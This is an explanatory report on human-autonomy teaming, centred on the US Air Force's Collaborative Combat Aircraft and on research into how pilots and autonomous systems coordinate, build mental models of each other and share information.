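# Human-autonomy teaming: training crews to work with autonomous systems and developing shared norms of behaviour

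## What a human-autonomy team is and how crews normally train

In human-autonomy teaming, people and autonomous machines work on the same task, and each depends on what the other does. The field draws on decades of research by psychologists and engineers on how pilots and plant operators cope with automatic equipment, and on how aircrews, ship crews and surgical teams learn to coordinate. It studies crews that must also coordinate with equipment that makes its own choices.

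### Automation, autonomy and the team

Automation is a machine doing a job that a person would otherwise do, following rules its designers fixed in advance. For example, when a pilot sets an autopilot to hold 30,000 feet, the autopilot measures the difference between that altitude and the aircraft's actual altitude, then moves the controls to correct it. It will hold 30,000 feet even if the aircraft is heading into a thunderstorm, because its rules don't cover weather.

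An autonomous system, also called an agent, is a machine that chooses its own actions within a task, without step-by-step human commands. In a driverless taxi, for example, the passenger chooses the destination, and the software picks the lane, judges whether a gap in the traffic is wide enough and steers round a parked lorry. The line between autonomy and automation is blurred, and a cruise control that keeps its distance and stays in lane is a borderline case. Still, the practical difference is large for the people who work with the machine. They can work out what an autopilot will do next if they know its rule and setting, but they cannot predict an autonomous system's next action from its order alone, because many different actions would carry out the same order.

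A human-autonomy team is one or more people and one or more autonomous systems that depend on each other to reach a common goal. For example, a fighter pilot might send an uncrewed jet ahead to search an area of sky and plan her own attack around what it finds. If the jet searches the wrong place, her plan fails, and if she gives it a poor order, its flight is wasted. A driverless taxi and its passenger are not a team in this sense, because the passenger contributes nothing to the driving. Researchers disagree about whether a machine like the jet should be called a "teammate".

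### How a human crew learns

Crew members have to learn both taskwork and teamwork. Taskwork is doing one's own job, which for a fighter pilot includes flying the aircraft, reading the radar and firing missiles within their range. Teamwork is coordinating with the others, which includes telling the wingman (the second pilot of a pair) which target one is taking, early enough for him to use the information and in words he expects. Being good at taskwork doesn't make someone good at teamwork, or the reverse. Two excellent pilots can both shoot at the same enemy and leave a second enemy untouched, and more gunnery practice won't correct that mistake.

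Students generally learn taskwork first, in classrooms, in cockpit trainers and in the air beside an instructor, who checks each skill before they start the next. Crews then practise together in simulators, sometimes with linked cockpits so that four pilots in separate rooms can fly the same fight. An instructor can freeze the scene, repeat a problem or fail an engine at the worst moment without endangering anyone. But a simulator reflects its designers' assumptions about the enemy and the physics, and where those are wrong, the crew will practise the wrong thing.

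Military aircrews then do most of their learning in a cycle of briefing, flying and debriefing. In the briefing, the flight lead, the pilot in charge of the formation, sets out the objective, the expected threat, who does what, and what each pilot will do if the radios fail or the plan stops working. After the flight, the crew reviews the mission, often for longer than the flight took. Working from recordings, the pilots reconstruct what happened, find where events departed from the plan, and trace each departure to a cause.

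Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, then commander of an Air Force experimental unit, described the method at a February 2026 panel, transcribed in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026). The crew asks why the wingman acted as he did at a given moment and keeps asking until it finds the root cause, which Jensen classifies as an error of perception, decision or execution.

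Sorting errors by type matters because each type needs a different remedy. Suppose a wingman fired at the wrong one of two approaching aircraft. If his radar display had merged the two and he never knew there was a choice, he needs practice with the radar. If he saw both but misapplied the rule for dividing targets, an instructor reviews the rule with him. If he chose correctly but pressed the wrong switch, more repetitions will help. But the debrief may also find that he did exactly what his instructors taught him and that the rule itself was bad. Then the fault lies in the tactics, the methods and procedures a crew uses to carry out a mission. (The US Air Force usually writes "tactics, techniques and procedures", or TTPs.) Weapons instructors and test squadrons gather such findings, try out a better rule and put it in the manuals, and crews then have to learn it.

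Every correction in this cycle, whether to one pilot's habits or to the whole force's tactics, therefore depends on people remembering it on the next mission. Corrections take time to learn, and crews forget some of what they learned between sorties. But because crews have to learn each change themselves, they know what has changed when they next fly.

### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), uncrewed jets designed to fly missions with crewed fighters, are the clearest current example of a military crew with both human and non-human members. The service wants them chiefly so that it can send more aircraft and missiles into a fight than it could with piloted jets alone. The two types are General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury (the Y marks a prototype). The work behind them goes back to Skyborg, an autonomy project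 that the Air Force Research Laboratory was running by 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*.

Each aircraft carries two layers of software. Flight autonomy is the safety-related layer, which keeps the aircraft stable, under control and able to perform basic functions. Mission autonomy makes the tactical choices, and Jensen described it to the panel as in effect the pilot in the seat. At take-off, for example, a human operator gives the order to the mission autonomy, which instructs the flight autonomy to get the aircraft off the runway.

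The government owns the standard interface between the layers, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture. Any compliant aircraft must have its own flight autonomy, and any compliant mission autonomy must be able to connect to it. The Air Force can therefore buy the mission autonomy and the aircraft from different firms. For flight tests, it paired Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software with the General Atomics jet and Shield AI's Hivemind with Anduril's. A Shield AI manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that moving Hivemind to a new type of aircraft takes only weeks.

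In late February 2026, a YFQ-44A flew under Hivemind and then, without landing, under Anduril's own Lattice software, completing a range of combat-like test points with each, as The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026) reported.

Separating the layers lets a firm rewrite the tactical software without changing the software that keeps the aircraft safe. Jensen has described a future in which his unit reports a fault after a flight and has the fix loaded by the next morning. But a pilot who can recognise a Fury by its shape may still not know how it will behave, because that depends on which mission autonomy is aboard and in which version. The standard sets how the layers connect, but two firms' software can still fight differently, and Jensen told the panel that the different packages and aircraft are not equally capable.

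### Directing a CCA from another cockpit

The Air Force calls the person in command the quarterback. This person sits in a crewed fighter and gives orders on a tablet. A datalink, a radio channel for digital messages, carries the orders to the CCA's mission autonomy and brings back reports, so the pilot can check whether the aircraft is doing what the pilot intended. An earlier trial used an MQ-20, a General Atomics drone, as a stand-in for CCA. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* describes the fighter's control equipment as the tablet and an added computing module, whose open design makes new software easier to install on the F-22.

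Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the acquisition of CCAs, told the February panel that when pilots first tried the interface, they wanted all the information and control over every small action. After watching the software perform hundreds of times in simulation, they asked to see less and began to give short orders, like football plays. This is one manager's recollection of pilots in a simulator. Jensen, on the same panel, said that managing other aircraft from a cockpit still takes quite a lot of mental effort, but he expects it to take less as the autonomy improves.

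A CCA works with more people than the single pilot implied by the term "quarterback." It can take off from a different base than the fighters it joins, and one pilot may hand control of it to another during a mission. Jensen expects that dozens of people may deal with a single aircraft in a day. Some people who never send it an order also depend on it. In Jensen's example of a strike package of 150 aircraft, everyone has to be able to count on the CCA to stay in its own block of airspace. For weapon release specifically, the U.S. Air Force says that it retains human oversight.

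### The unit at Nellis

The Experimental Operations Unit, a squadron-sized organisation at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, is responsible for working out how to use all this. New aircraft ordinarily go from laboratory to prototype, then through engineering tests and tests for military use. Front-line crews work out what to do with them only after that. Jensen said this usually takes 10 to 15 years and that his unit was aiming for two or three. The unit brings operators in while the aircraft are still prototypes, so that tactics exist when the first production jets arrive.

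In April 2026 the unit led an exercise with the YFQ-44A at Edwards Air Force Base in California. According to the U.S. Air Force, the exercise brought together the commands responsible for testing and operations so that operators could do hands-on experiments early in development.

The unit also has to determine who will serve in the future CCA squadrons, and whether the Air Force can use its existing specialists or must train a new kind.

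Jensen compares handling mission autonomy to handling a student pilot. It must first stay in its airspace, fly and avoid other aircraft, and the unit gives it harder problems as confidence grows. The comparison makes good sense as a testing plan but is limited as a description of learning, because a student improves by flying, whereas a CCA that has flown badly improves when engineers change its software. Jensen also listed among the machine's advantages that it needs no food, crew rest or proficiency training, all of which the humans who fly with it still need.

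### Where the programme stands in late 2026

The programme moved from prototypes to production within the year. In June the Air Force awarded production contracts to General Atomics and Anduril, and on 17 June Shield AI (2026) announced a production contract for mission autonomy. In July a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. In November a YFQ-42A did the same from an internal weapons bay, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026).

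Teamwork with human pilots has developed more slowly than flying and shooting. Over the summer, crewed fighters flew alongside both types for the first time but did not control them. A fighter pilot first controlled one in early October, giving high-level directives to a single YFQ-44A from an F-22, the stealth fighter that the Air Force will pair with CCAs first. D'Urso (2026) reported in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that the drone's software turned the directives into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The flight showed that a pilot can direct a real CCA from a tablet in the air, but one pilot with one drone is still far from the mixed formations that the Air Force wants.

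CCAs have meanwhile begun to fly with each other. Several flew in formation under Hivemind on 26 October, according to *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026). When the news came out on 10 November, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that they had also carried out tactics for fighting other aircraft from beyond visual range.

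The US Air Force is making its first attempt to put CCAs into a large force in December. Trevithick and Altman (2026) reported on 3 December, in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s had flown about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida to join Emerald Flag. The exercise focuses on the networks and command links that CCAs rely on. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the Experimental Operations Unit's director of operations, had said in September that the CCAs would play a small part. He expected the trust that pilots gain there to be as valuable as finding out whether the radio and the buttons work. The Air Force told DefenseScoop that it would release only limited details afterwards, so outsiders may learn little about the outcome.

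The Air Force plans to have far more than four CCAs. In June its stated goal was more than 150 by the end of the decade, and Trevithick and Altman give its aim as at least 500 by 2032. A few test pilots in Nevada can learn how a few prototypes behave by working with them every day, but ordinary squadrons will have to be taught. What to teach them depends on three questions. How do the pilot and the autonomous system come to understand each other well enough for each to act on what the other is about to do? What must people learn beyond flying their own aircraft and coordinating with other humans? And what changes when an error is fixed with new software, which alters the aircraft but not the pilot's memory of it? Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center at Nellis, was asked a version of the last question at the February panel and said the service was not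 there yet.

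## Teammate or supervised machine

People who write about CCAs often call them wingmen, as in the title of the Harvard Belfer Center paper *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (2025). A human wingman has his own job in the formation, his leader depends on him to do it, and the Air Force can court-martial him if he does it recklessly. A CCA also has a job that its pilot depends on, but it can't be court-martialed. Researchers can accept both facts and still disagree about whether "teammate" is the right word. The dispute matters to crews because working with a teammate and supervising a machine call for different skills.

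### The case for "teammate"

*Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) uses a definition that researchers drew up for groups of people, in which a team is a group of members with different roles who depend on each other and pursue a common goal. The definition doesn't require the members to be human, and the book counts a person and a working animal as a team. A search dog, for example, follows a scent that its handler can't smell, while the handler decides where to search and when to rest the dog. Neither would find a missing hiker alone. By the same reasoning, an autonomous system is a teammate if it has its own role and depends on the people it works with, as they depend on it.

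In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a 2022 review, O'Neill and colleagues add that the machine must have agency, meaning some power to direct its own behaviour. An autopilot holding an altitude would fail this test. McNeese, in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, asks for a "significant degree" of agency, so it is debatable whether a cruise control that stays in lane would qualify. The reviewers found 76 empirical articles on teams that met their definition. The count shows how much evidence exists, but it can't settle the dispute, because the reviewers used their own definition to select the studies.

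The argument depends mainly on interdependence. The National Academies committee thinks that dividing the work by listing what machines and people each do better is not enough. It points to co-active design, a method from Johnson and colleagues that begins with what the parties need from each other. When a pilot sends a CCA ahead to search, for example, a list of strengths would assign the search to the CCA and the decision to attack to the pilot. It would leave out that the pilot needs the results before she commits to a turn, and that the CCA will search the wrong part of the sky if she changes course without updating it. A designer who begins with those two needs will build in a report before the turn and a quick way to pass on the new course.

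The committee sets few other conditions for calling a machine a teammate. In its view, the machine need not resemble a person or have equal rank with one, and who controls whom is a separate question from who is on the team. It even considers human-like features misleading, because machines differ from people in many ways. McCarthy (2023), in *Tools or Teammates?*, put the question to other human-factors researchers in an online discussion. Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University replied that people may do better to think of machine teammates as members of another species.

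### The case for supervision

Under supervisory control, a person gives a machine a task, monitors its work and steps in when something goes wrong. The person can leave more or fewer of the decisions to the machine. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a 2022 experiment in which one person worked with four agents looking for targets, used four settings. In the manual setting, the agents detected objects and the person identified them. With "advice", the agents suggested an identification; with "consent", they marked one for the person to confirm or change; and with "veto", their marking stood unless the person changed it. Despite the title, the person has a supervisor's powers in all four settings, and does less identifying and more checking as the agents take on more.

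Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects to the word "teammate". In a book extract, *Hitting the Books*, he argues that computers are very different from human teammates, and the first difference he lists is that they are not legally or morally responsible. He prefers "tele-bots", a word for devices that people control. A critic quoted in SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers* says the teammate metaphor also encourages designers to imitate human abilities when they could exploit the ones that only computers have. In the same article, Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan warns that people who treat human-like robots as peers may misuse them out of emotional attachment, expect them to bear responsibility, or misunderstand what they are for.

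Other critics argue that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and reject them from the team. Human teammates coordinate partly through mental models of one another, or working beliefs about what the others will do.

Much of this disagreement is about what "teammate" means. The National Academies committee defines a teammate by role and dependence, while Shneiderman uses the ordinary meaning, in which a teammate can share the blame. A CCA fits the committee's definition but not the ordinary one. There is also the factual question of whether calling a machine a teammate misleads the people who work with it, and the evidence on that is mixed. In the discussion that McCarthy started, Stephanie Tulk Jesso of SUNY Binghamton supported the critics' view by citing research in which just giving a self-driving car a human name and voice raised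 people's trust in it. But Christopher Miller, an industry researcher, pointed out that users regularly treat machines as teammates anyway, so dropping the word wouldn't end the habit. And according to *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review, people in workplaces tend to see AI as a subordinate rather than a true teammate, which suggests that many of them are not misled.

"Tool" can mislead too. Michael Rayo of Ohio State University argued in the same discussion that it hides how much a machine that draws inferences changes its user's thinking. For example, a CCA that reports two aircraft to the north affects where its pilot looks. Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, call the debate "sterile" and propose the term "sidekick". Stephen Gilbert of Iowa State University thought the label mattered less than whether people know what an agent can do for them and to them. His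 point is the most useful for training, because a crew can learn what a CCA will do without agreeing on what to call it.

### One play, two directors

Suppose a pilot orders a play called "screen north", an invented example of the short orders described earlier. Two CCAs fly ahead, spread out and search the northern sky, and the mission autonomy chooses their heights, spacing and turns. Halfway through, the pilot runs low on fuel and passes both aircraft to a second pilot.

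Supervisory control describes authority well here. The play is an order, the pilot can cancel it, and one identifiable human is in charge at every moment. If a CCA strays out of its airspace, investigators can find out who was directing it, whereas knowing that it belonged to a team wouldn't tell them. An article in Communications of the ACM uses the co-pilot as a metaphor for AI on similar grounds, since the pilot assigns and withdraws the co-pilot's tasks and keeps ultimate responsibility. But a co-pilot is plainly a member of the crew, so taking orders shouldn't disqualify a CCA from being a teammate.

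But a record of who has control leaves out most of what the second pilot needs. He has to know which play is running, how much of the sky the CCAs have covered and what his colleague meant to do with the result. Other pilots in the formation may be relying on the screen without having given an order, and they need to know if he cancels it. A human wingman would remember much of this and could warn the second pilot if a new order conflicted with what the first had wanted. A CCA can do that only if its software stores the first pilot's purpose and reports it. Otherwise the two pilots have to pass it on themselves, even if a working agreement already fixes when control changes hands. A CCA is therefore a supervised machine in terms of authority, but the people and the aircraft depend on each other to do the work.

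### Two experiments

One experiment compared the two arrangements. Twenty-four people each ran a control station for several simulated unmanned vehicles defending a base, sharing the work with a teammate. In the supervisory arrangement, the participant directed how the two divided the tasks. In the other, the participant and teammate each did the tasks assigned to their fixed role. Every participant worked under both arrangements at two levels of mission complexity, in four 30-minute trials. Some had a human teammate throughout, and the rest had an autonomous one.

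Teams with fixed roles performed better on every measure and had a lower workload. Pairs of people performed no differently from people paired with the autonomous system, though they communicated more and rated their teammates higher for trust and reliability. The results are good evidence for fixed roles, at least in a short mission whose tasks are known beforehand, but weaker evidence for thinking of the machine as a teammate. An operator who no longer has to direct the division of work may have more time for her own tasks, whether or not she sees the machine as a teammate. With only 24 people split between human and autonomous partners, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two kinds of team.

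In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues studied what happens when the machine takes over a safety task. In a simulator cabin, 28 people each played an intelligence analyst aboard an aircraft that flew itself. They searched for armed enemy ships among fishing boats and cargo ships, and the aircraft took damage if it flew within range of an enemy's weapons. With the "Waypoint" behaviour, the automated pilot followed a set search pattern, and the analyst had to steer it round danger by choosing a new point on the map. With "Collision Avoidance", the automated pilot steered round danger without the analyst's help.

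The automated pilot could fail because of how its avoidance rule works. For each enemy ship, the software computes a number *h*, which is positive outside the weapon's range and zero at its edge. It then permits only manoeuvres that satisfy d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*), where α is a function that equals zero when *h* does. This limits how fast *h* can fall and stops it from falling at all at the edge, so the aircraft can approach a ship but can't cross into its weapon's range. Of the permitted manoeuvres, the software picks the one closest to what it would otherwise have flown. Each ship adds another limit, however, and where several weapon ranges overlap, there may be no manoeuvre that satisfies them all.

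*Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, describes the simulator study in more detail. The easier scenarios had 10 ships moving at 5 knots, and the harder ones had 20 at 15 knots. Of the 27 people in that analysis, 22 had no flight experience. The paper also covers two further behaviours. In one, the automated pilot could decline the analyst's request for a new course, and in the other it would suggest a better search pattern for the analyst to accept or reject.

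In the easier scenarios, the aircraft took almost no damage under either Waypoint or Collision Avoidance. In the harder ones, damage rose under Waypoint, while Collision Avoidance kept it low in most runs, though missions took longer. In a few runs the software found no permitted manoeuvre and gave no warning. The aircraft then flew on into range and took damage whenever the analyst failed to reroute it.

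After each scenario, the analysts answered a question about the situation around them. In the harder scenarios, 70.3% passed under Waypoint and 44.4% under Collision Avoidance, a gap of about seven people. In the easier ones, there was no difference. Eye trackers showed the analysts looking at the display just as much when the machine was avoiding the ships for them, so the gap does not appear to come from looking away. Some of it may come from differences in the questions. One from the harder Waypoint scenario asked how many red targets had appeared, while one from the harder Collision Avoidance scenario asked which quarter of the search area had held the fewest ships, which seems harder to answer from memory.

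The analysts' opinions also bear on the dispute about words. They were satisfied with the automated pilot's commitment and contribution, but most found it uncooperative and hard to interact with. Two of the 28, both unfamiliar with AI, misunderstood it in the way the critics fear. They read its movements as steps towards goals of its own or as suggestions to them, although its designers had built in neither.

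In the 2025 thesis *Human-AI Collaboration Aboard Crewed Autonomous Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Aircraft*, Agbeyibor went on to test safety margins that adapt to the operator's attention. These margins improved safety and kept the mission efficient. They also make the analyst and the aircraft depend on each other, since the analyst relies on the aircraft to keep clear of the ships and the aircraft's flight path depends on how closely the analyst is watching.

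### What crews have to practise

A supervisor has to know what normal behaviour looks like, where and how often to look, and how to step in in time. Those skills would have helped the analysts whose aircraft flew on into range. They needed to notice that its track was heading for a ring on the map and choose another point. Instructors could teach these skills by making an automated pilot fail without warning in a simulator, often enough that trainees keep checking it.

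That practice wouldn't have helped in an experiment that the National Academies committee describes, in which a synthetic teammate worked with people to control a remotely piloted aircraft. It could communicate in a restricted form of ordinary language, but it didn't anticipate what the others needed to know. They had to ask, which slowed the team in dealing with its targets. The people then adopted the machine's way of working, and coordination broke down across the whole team. There was no malfunction of the kind a supervisor would look for. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a 2026 review, also cites a lack of anticipation as the reason mixed teams score lower on coordinated awareness of a situation, especially when something unexpected happens. People in such a team need practice in asking the machine for information it doesn't offer, and in continuing to offer information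 to each other.

The right mix of skills probably varies with the machine. In *There's no “I” in HAT*, Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues set out to identify the skills people need at different levels of autonomy. Johnson, McNeese and colleagues (2021) examined two training approaches for teams working in degraded conditions. The training targeted both communication and how well people's reliance on the machine matched its dependability.

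Most real systems will call for both, and the two experiments suggest why they are hard to separate. A pilot who directs a CCA from task to task knows what she last told it to do. Fixed roles spare her the work of directing it, but she may then not think about the aircraft for several minutes before she has to correct it or hand it over. An instructor could rehearse correction and handover together by having a simulated CCA drift towards the edge of its airspace just as one pilot passes it to another. The first pilot should mention the drift and the second should check for it, and the debrief can establish whether either of them did.

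## How operators and autonomous systems come to understand each other

In the handover drill just described, the first pilot can mention the drift only if she recognises it, so she has to know how the CCA normally flies. That knowledge is part of her mental model of the aircraft, which covers what it will do and when it will fail. The aircraft needs a corresponding model of the pilot, because its software has to infer what she wants done from a two-word order and keep track of what she already knows. The pilot develops her model through training and flying, and engineers build the aircraft's.

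### How a mental model forms

Instruction usually comes first. An instructor might tell a pilot that a CCA on a search turns back two miles before the edge of its sector. This gives her a rule before she first flies with the aircraft, but only for the cases the instructor mentioned. During a flight, the tablet in her cockpit shows her when the CCA is turning and where the edge lies. She also learns from repeated outcomes. She will probably stop checking once the CCA has turned back on twenty searches, but she will start again if it fails to turn on one.

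People can also learn the wrong lesson from outcomes, because they rarely leave odd behaviour unexplained. *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams* (van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2025) describes a laptop simulation in which people searched an earthquake zone with a robot partner, and mud slowed both of them down. One participant watched the robot walk through mud and concluded that only robots were allowed to. The robot's program took no account of mud until someone pointed out the effect. The robot also stood in doorways to shelter from coming tremors, and many participants who had received no explanation thought it was doing nothing.

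A pilot could make the same mistake. If a CCA climbs for no obvious reason, she may decide that it has detected a threat and turn away. When no threat appears, she may take that as proof that turning away worked.

### Error boundaries

An error boundary is the line between the situations a system handles correctly and those in which it makes errors. Suppose a CCA uses a camera to identify other aircraft, and its identifications are reliable in clear air but not in haze. A pilot who knows this can accept them on a clear day and check them on a hazy one. A pilot who thinks the camera works well in haze will accept wrong identifications, while one who thinks it fails under any cloud will waste time checking correct ones.

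A pilot can easily learn that the camera errs in haze, because haze is a single condition that she can see for herself. A failure that occurs only when haze, a low sun and a target below the horizon coincide is harder to learn. If each condition occurs on a third of flights, independently of the others, all three coincide on one flight in 27. She may fly for months without seeing the failure, and when she does see it, she won't know which conditions caused it. Inconsistent errors are also hard to learn. If the camera errs on 30% of hazy flights, a pilot who has flown three of them has about one chance in three (0.7³ ≈ 0.34) of having seen no error, and she may conclude that haze is harmless.

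The more accurate of two systems isn't always the better one for a crew. If a camera errs on 4% of targets at random, the pilot has to check every target or accept the errors. A camera that errs on 6%, but only in haze, can serve her better because she can catch most of its errors by checking on hazy days. If a software correction changes the conditions in which the camera errs, she loses that advantage, and her experience of earlier flights can mislead her.

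### Seeing, predicting and directing

*Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) lists co-active design's three requirements for joint work as observability, predictability and directability. A machine is observable if the people around it can see what it is doing and what state it is in. It is predictable if they can tell what it will do next well enough to plan around it, and directable if they can change what it does. A CCA would give its pilot a little of each if it reported its fuel, always turned left at the end of a search leg, and broke off on a single command.

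A machine can have one of these properties without the others. A bullet, for example, is highly predictable, but nobody can redirect it. Still, the properties can partly substitute for one another. A pilot needs fewer reports from an aircraft whose next move she can already predict.

Observability is easy to overlook because two people in a cockpit have it without trying. Each sees the other's hand go to the controls. *Human-Automation Teaming*, by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, describes a series of NASA experiments. In an early one, ten two-pilot crews flew difficult diversions, sometimes side by side and sometimes from separate stations. When the pilots were apart, they seemed less sure who was flying the aircraft, whether the other was entering a new altitude, and whether he had finished, even though they shared a language and professional training. A pilot directing a CCA can observe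 it only through its reports and her display.

### Agent transparency

A designer can restore some of what is missing by having the machine report on itself. The US Army report *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Boyce and colleagues, 2014) sets out a model for deciding what the machine should report. According to *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, level 1 of the model covers the agent's current actions and plans, level 2 its reasoning, and level 3 the outcomes it projects. Suppose a CCA turns north-east. At level 1, it would report that it is going to search the north-east sector. Level 2 would add that it lost a radar contact there, and level 3 that it should finish in four minutes with fuel for one more sector. Knowing the reason allows the pilot to object. If she knows that the lost contact was a friendly tanker,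 she can cancel the search.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* tested agent transparency with people managing several unmanned vehicles at once. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the agent's recommendation was wrong because it left out outside information, such as the commander's intent or fresh intelligence. A participant who always accepted the recommendation would therefore have been right 62.5% of the time, and could do better only by noticing what the agent had left out.

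Performance, trust and perceived usability all rose with transparency. The agent was wrong often enough that a rise in trust alone would be worrying, but participants also made better choices, which suggests that they didn't simply accept more of its recommendations. The added information did not increase their workload or response times.

### A planning aid that answers back

Reports like these only pass information from the machine to the person, and the NASA group wanted pilots to be able to reply. It was studying whether one airline pilot, with help from automation and the ground, could do the work of two, and it had built a planner that recommended airports for diverting aircraft. In an early version, one user could not tell whether the planner gave priority to weather, distance or time, and so relied on personal judgement instead.

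The researchers then put the planner's priorities on the screen as sliders. A pilot who cared more about arriving soon than about the airport's services could raise the weight on arrival time and watch the recommendations change. In the ground-station version, the operator began by choosing one of 13 plays, each for a particular kind of problem. The play set the starting weights and brought up a checklist with the operator's tasks in white and the automation's in blue, but the operator still made the final decision.

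For the flight-deck study, Battiste and colleagues put these tools on an electronic flight bag, the tablet on which airline pilots keep charts and manuals. Twelve airline pilots each flew three 15-minute scenarios with the tools and three without. The pilots clearly preferred having the tools, but their ratings of workload, awareness of the situation and trust did not differ between the two conditions.

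The paper's abstract is more favourable, and reports that pilots found diversion decisions easier and their workload lower. Both could be true if the pilots praised the aid when asked about it but rated the flights themselves much the same. With 12 pilots, the comparison could also have missed a modest benefit. In an earlier study, four dispatchers and two pilots used similar tools on the ground to follow about 30 aircraft. Their workload fell, both by their own ratings and by a measure of where they looked. The tools may save more effort when there is more to watch. Neither study's ratings establish that anyone chose a better airport.

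### The limit of attention

An airline pilot choosing a diversion airport may have several minutes to move sliders, but a fighter pilot in combat may have seconds. On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's top acquisition office, told a training and simulation conference that he thinks "we risk drowning people in the data" once the service has connected everything, as Trevithick (2026) reported in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*. He compared what pilots need to a phone, which is extremely complex inside and simple to use.

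The Air Force hasn't made clear how many CCAs it expects one person to manage. Past proposals range from three to eight per crewed fighter. If eight CCAs each sent one item at each of the three transparency levels every minute, the pilot would receive 24 items a minute while flying her own jet.

Cropsey gave no measurements, and he was speaking as an acquisition official about a system still in development. But his warning fits what Jensen said in February about the mental effort of managing other aircraft from a cockpit. The transparency experiment does not contradict it, because the participants managed vehicles without also flying a fighter. An addition that creates no extra burden in that setting may create a large one in a cockpit.

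A pilot with a good mental model of a CCA needs less information from it. The pilots whom Helfrich described presumably asked to see less because they could by then predict much of what the display showed. A CCA could then report only exceptions and explain its reasons only when the pilot asks. However, she may take longer to notice a change in its behaviour because she has stopped looking at the details that would reveal it.

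### What the software has to infer

Explanations help people form better models of a machine, but Lindley and colleagues point out that this is often one-sided, because the machine keeps no model of the person. When they write that an agent "understands" something, they mean that it maintains certain representations and acts in keeping with them, and they make no claim about inner experience. In that sense, a CCA has to understand at least three things about its crew.

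A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) has to interpret orders. "Screen north" doesn't specify how far to go, when to stop or what the search is for. If the pilot wants warning of enemy fighters before she turns, and some appear to the north-east, a CCA that ignores them because they are outside the northern sector has followed the order but failed to give her the warning she needed. The CCA also has to track what its teammates know. A pilot who has just taken over control of the CCA hasn't seen the contact report that his colleague read two minutes ago. Finally, it has to predict what information they will need, such as its fuel state before a pilot commits it to a longer search.

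Pilots can make interpretation easier by wording their orders carefully. They can do much less about the other two, because people can't ask for information they don't know exists. Even useful information can be a nuisance if it comes at the wrong time, as it did when the voice system in one of NASA's ground stations talked over the operator and the pilot.

### A synthetic pilot in a three-person crew

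Researchers in Arizona have studied these abilities for years in a simulated drone control station. Three people, or two people and a machine, work together to photograph targets on the ground. The navigator plans the route and tells the pilot about the next target and any limits on height and speed. The pilot flies the drone and agrees with the photographer on a height and speed that suit the camera settings. After taking the picture, the photographer tells the others whether it is good enough. They communicate by text, and none of them can do the job alone because each has information the others lack.

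The Air Force Research Laboratory built a synthetic pilot for this task using ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking. The synthetic pilot had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. In 120 test runs with simple software partners, it scored 889 for its own flying, higher than the average human pilot scored in the later experiment.

In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) put a synthetic pilot on 10 teams with human navigators and photographers. Another 10 teams had a novice human pilot. On the last 10, an experimenter played the pilot and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moment. Each team flew five missions of up to 40 minutes.

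| Average result | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Scripted pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's own score (from 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Team's overall score (from 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Efficiency at targets (from 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| General status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

The synthetic pilot's own score fell from 889 with software partners to 608 with people, partly because of technical faults. In four missions, it stopped responding even to well-formed messages. Its teams matched the novices overall, as the difference between 293 and 249 was too small to rule out chance, but took longer to get a good photograph. Time at the target depends heavily on whether each member has the right information on arrival.

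This is the synthetic teammate that the National Academies committee wrote about, whose human partners adopted its way of working. Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019), in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, call this spread of one member's communication habits through the team entrainment. Teams with the synthetic pilot asked for information more often than they volunteered it, and they asked about the same number of questions throughout the missions. Members of the human teams asked one another fewer questions as the missions went on, which suggests that they were learning to supply information before being asked.

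There are other explanations for part of the pattern. A quiet pilot lowers a team's count of status updates even if the other two write as much as ever. The navigator and photographer also had a template for their messages, because the software couldn't handle the full range of ordinary language. The template may have discouraged them from adding helpful remarks, so their stiffness could come partly from the instructions as well as from the pilot's example.

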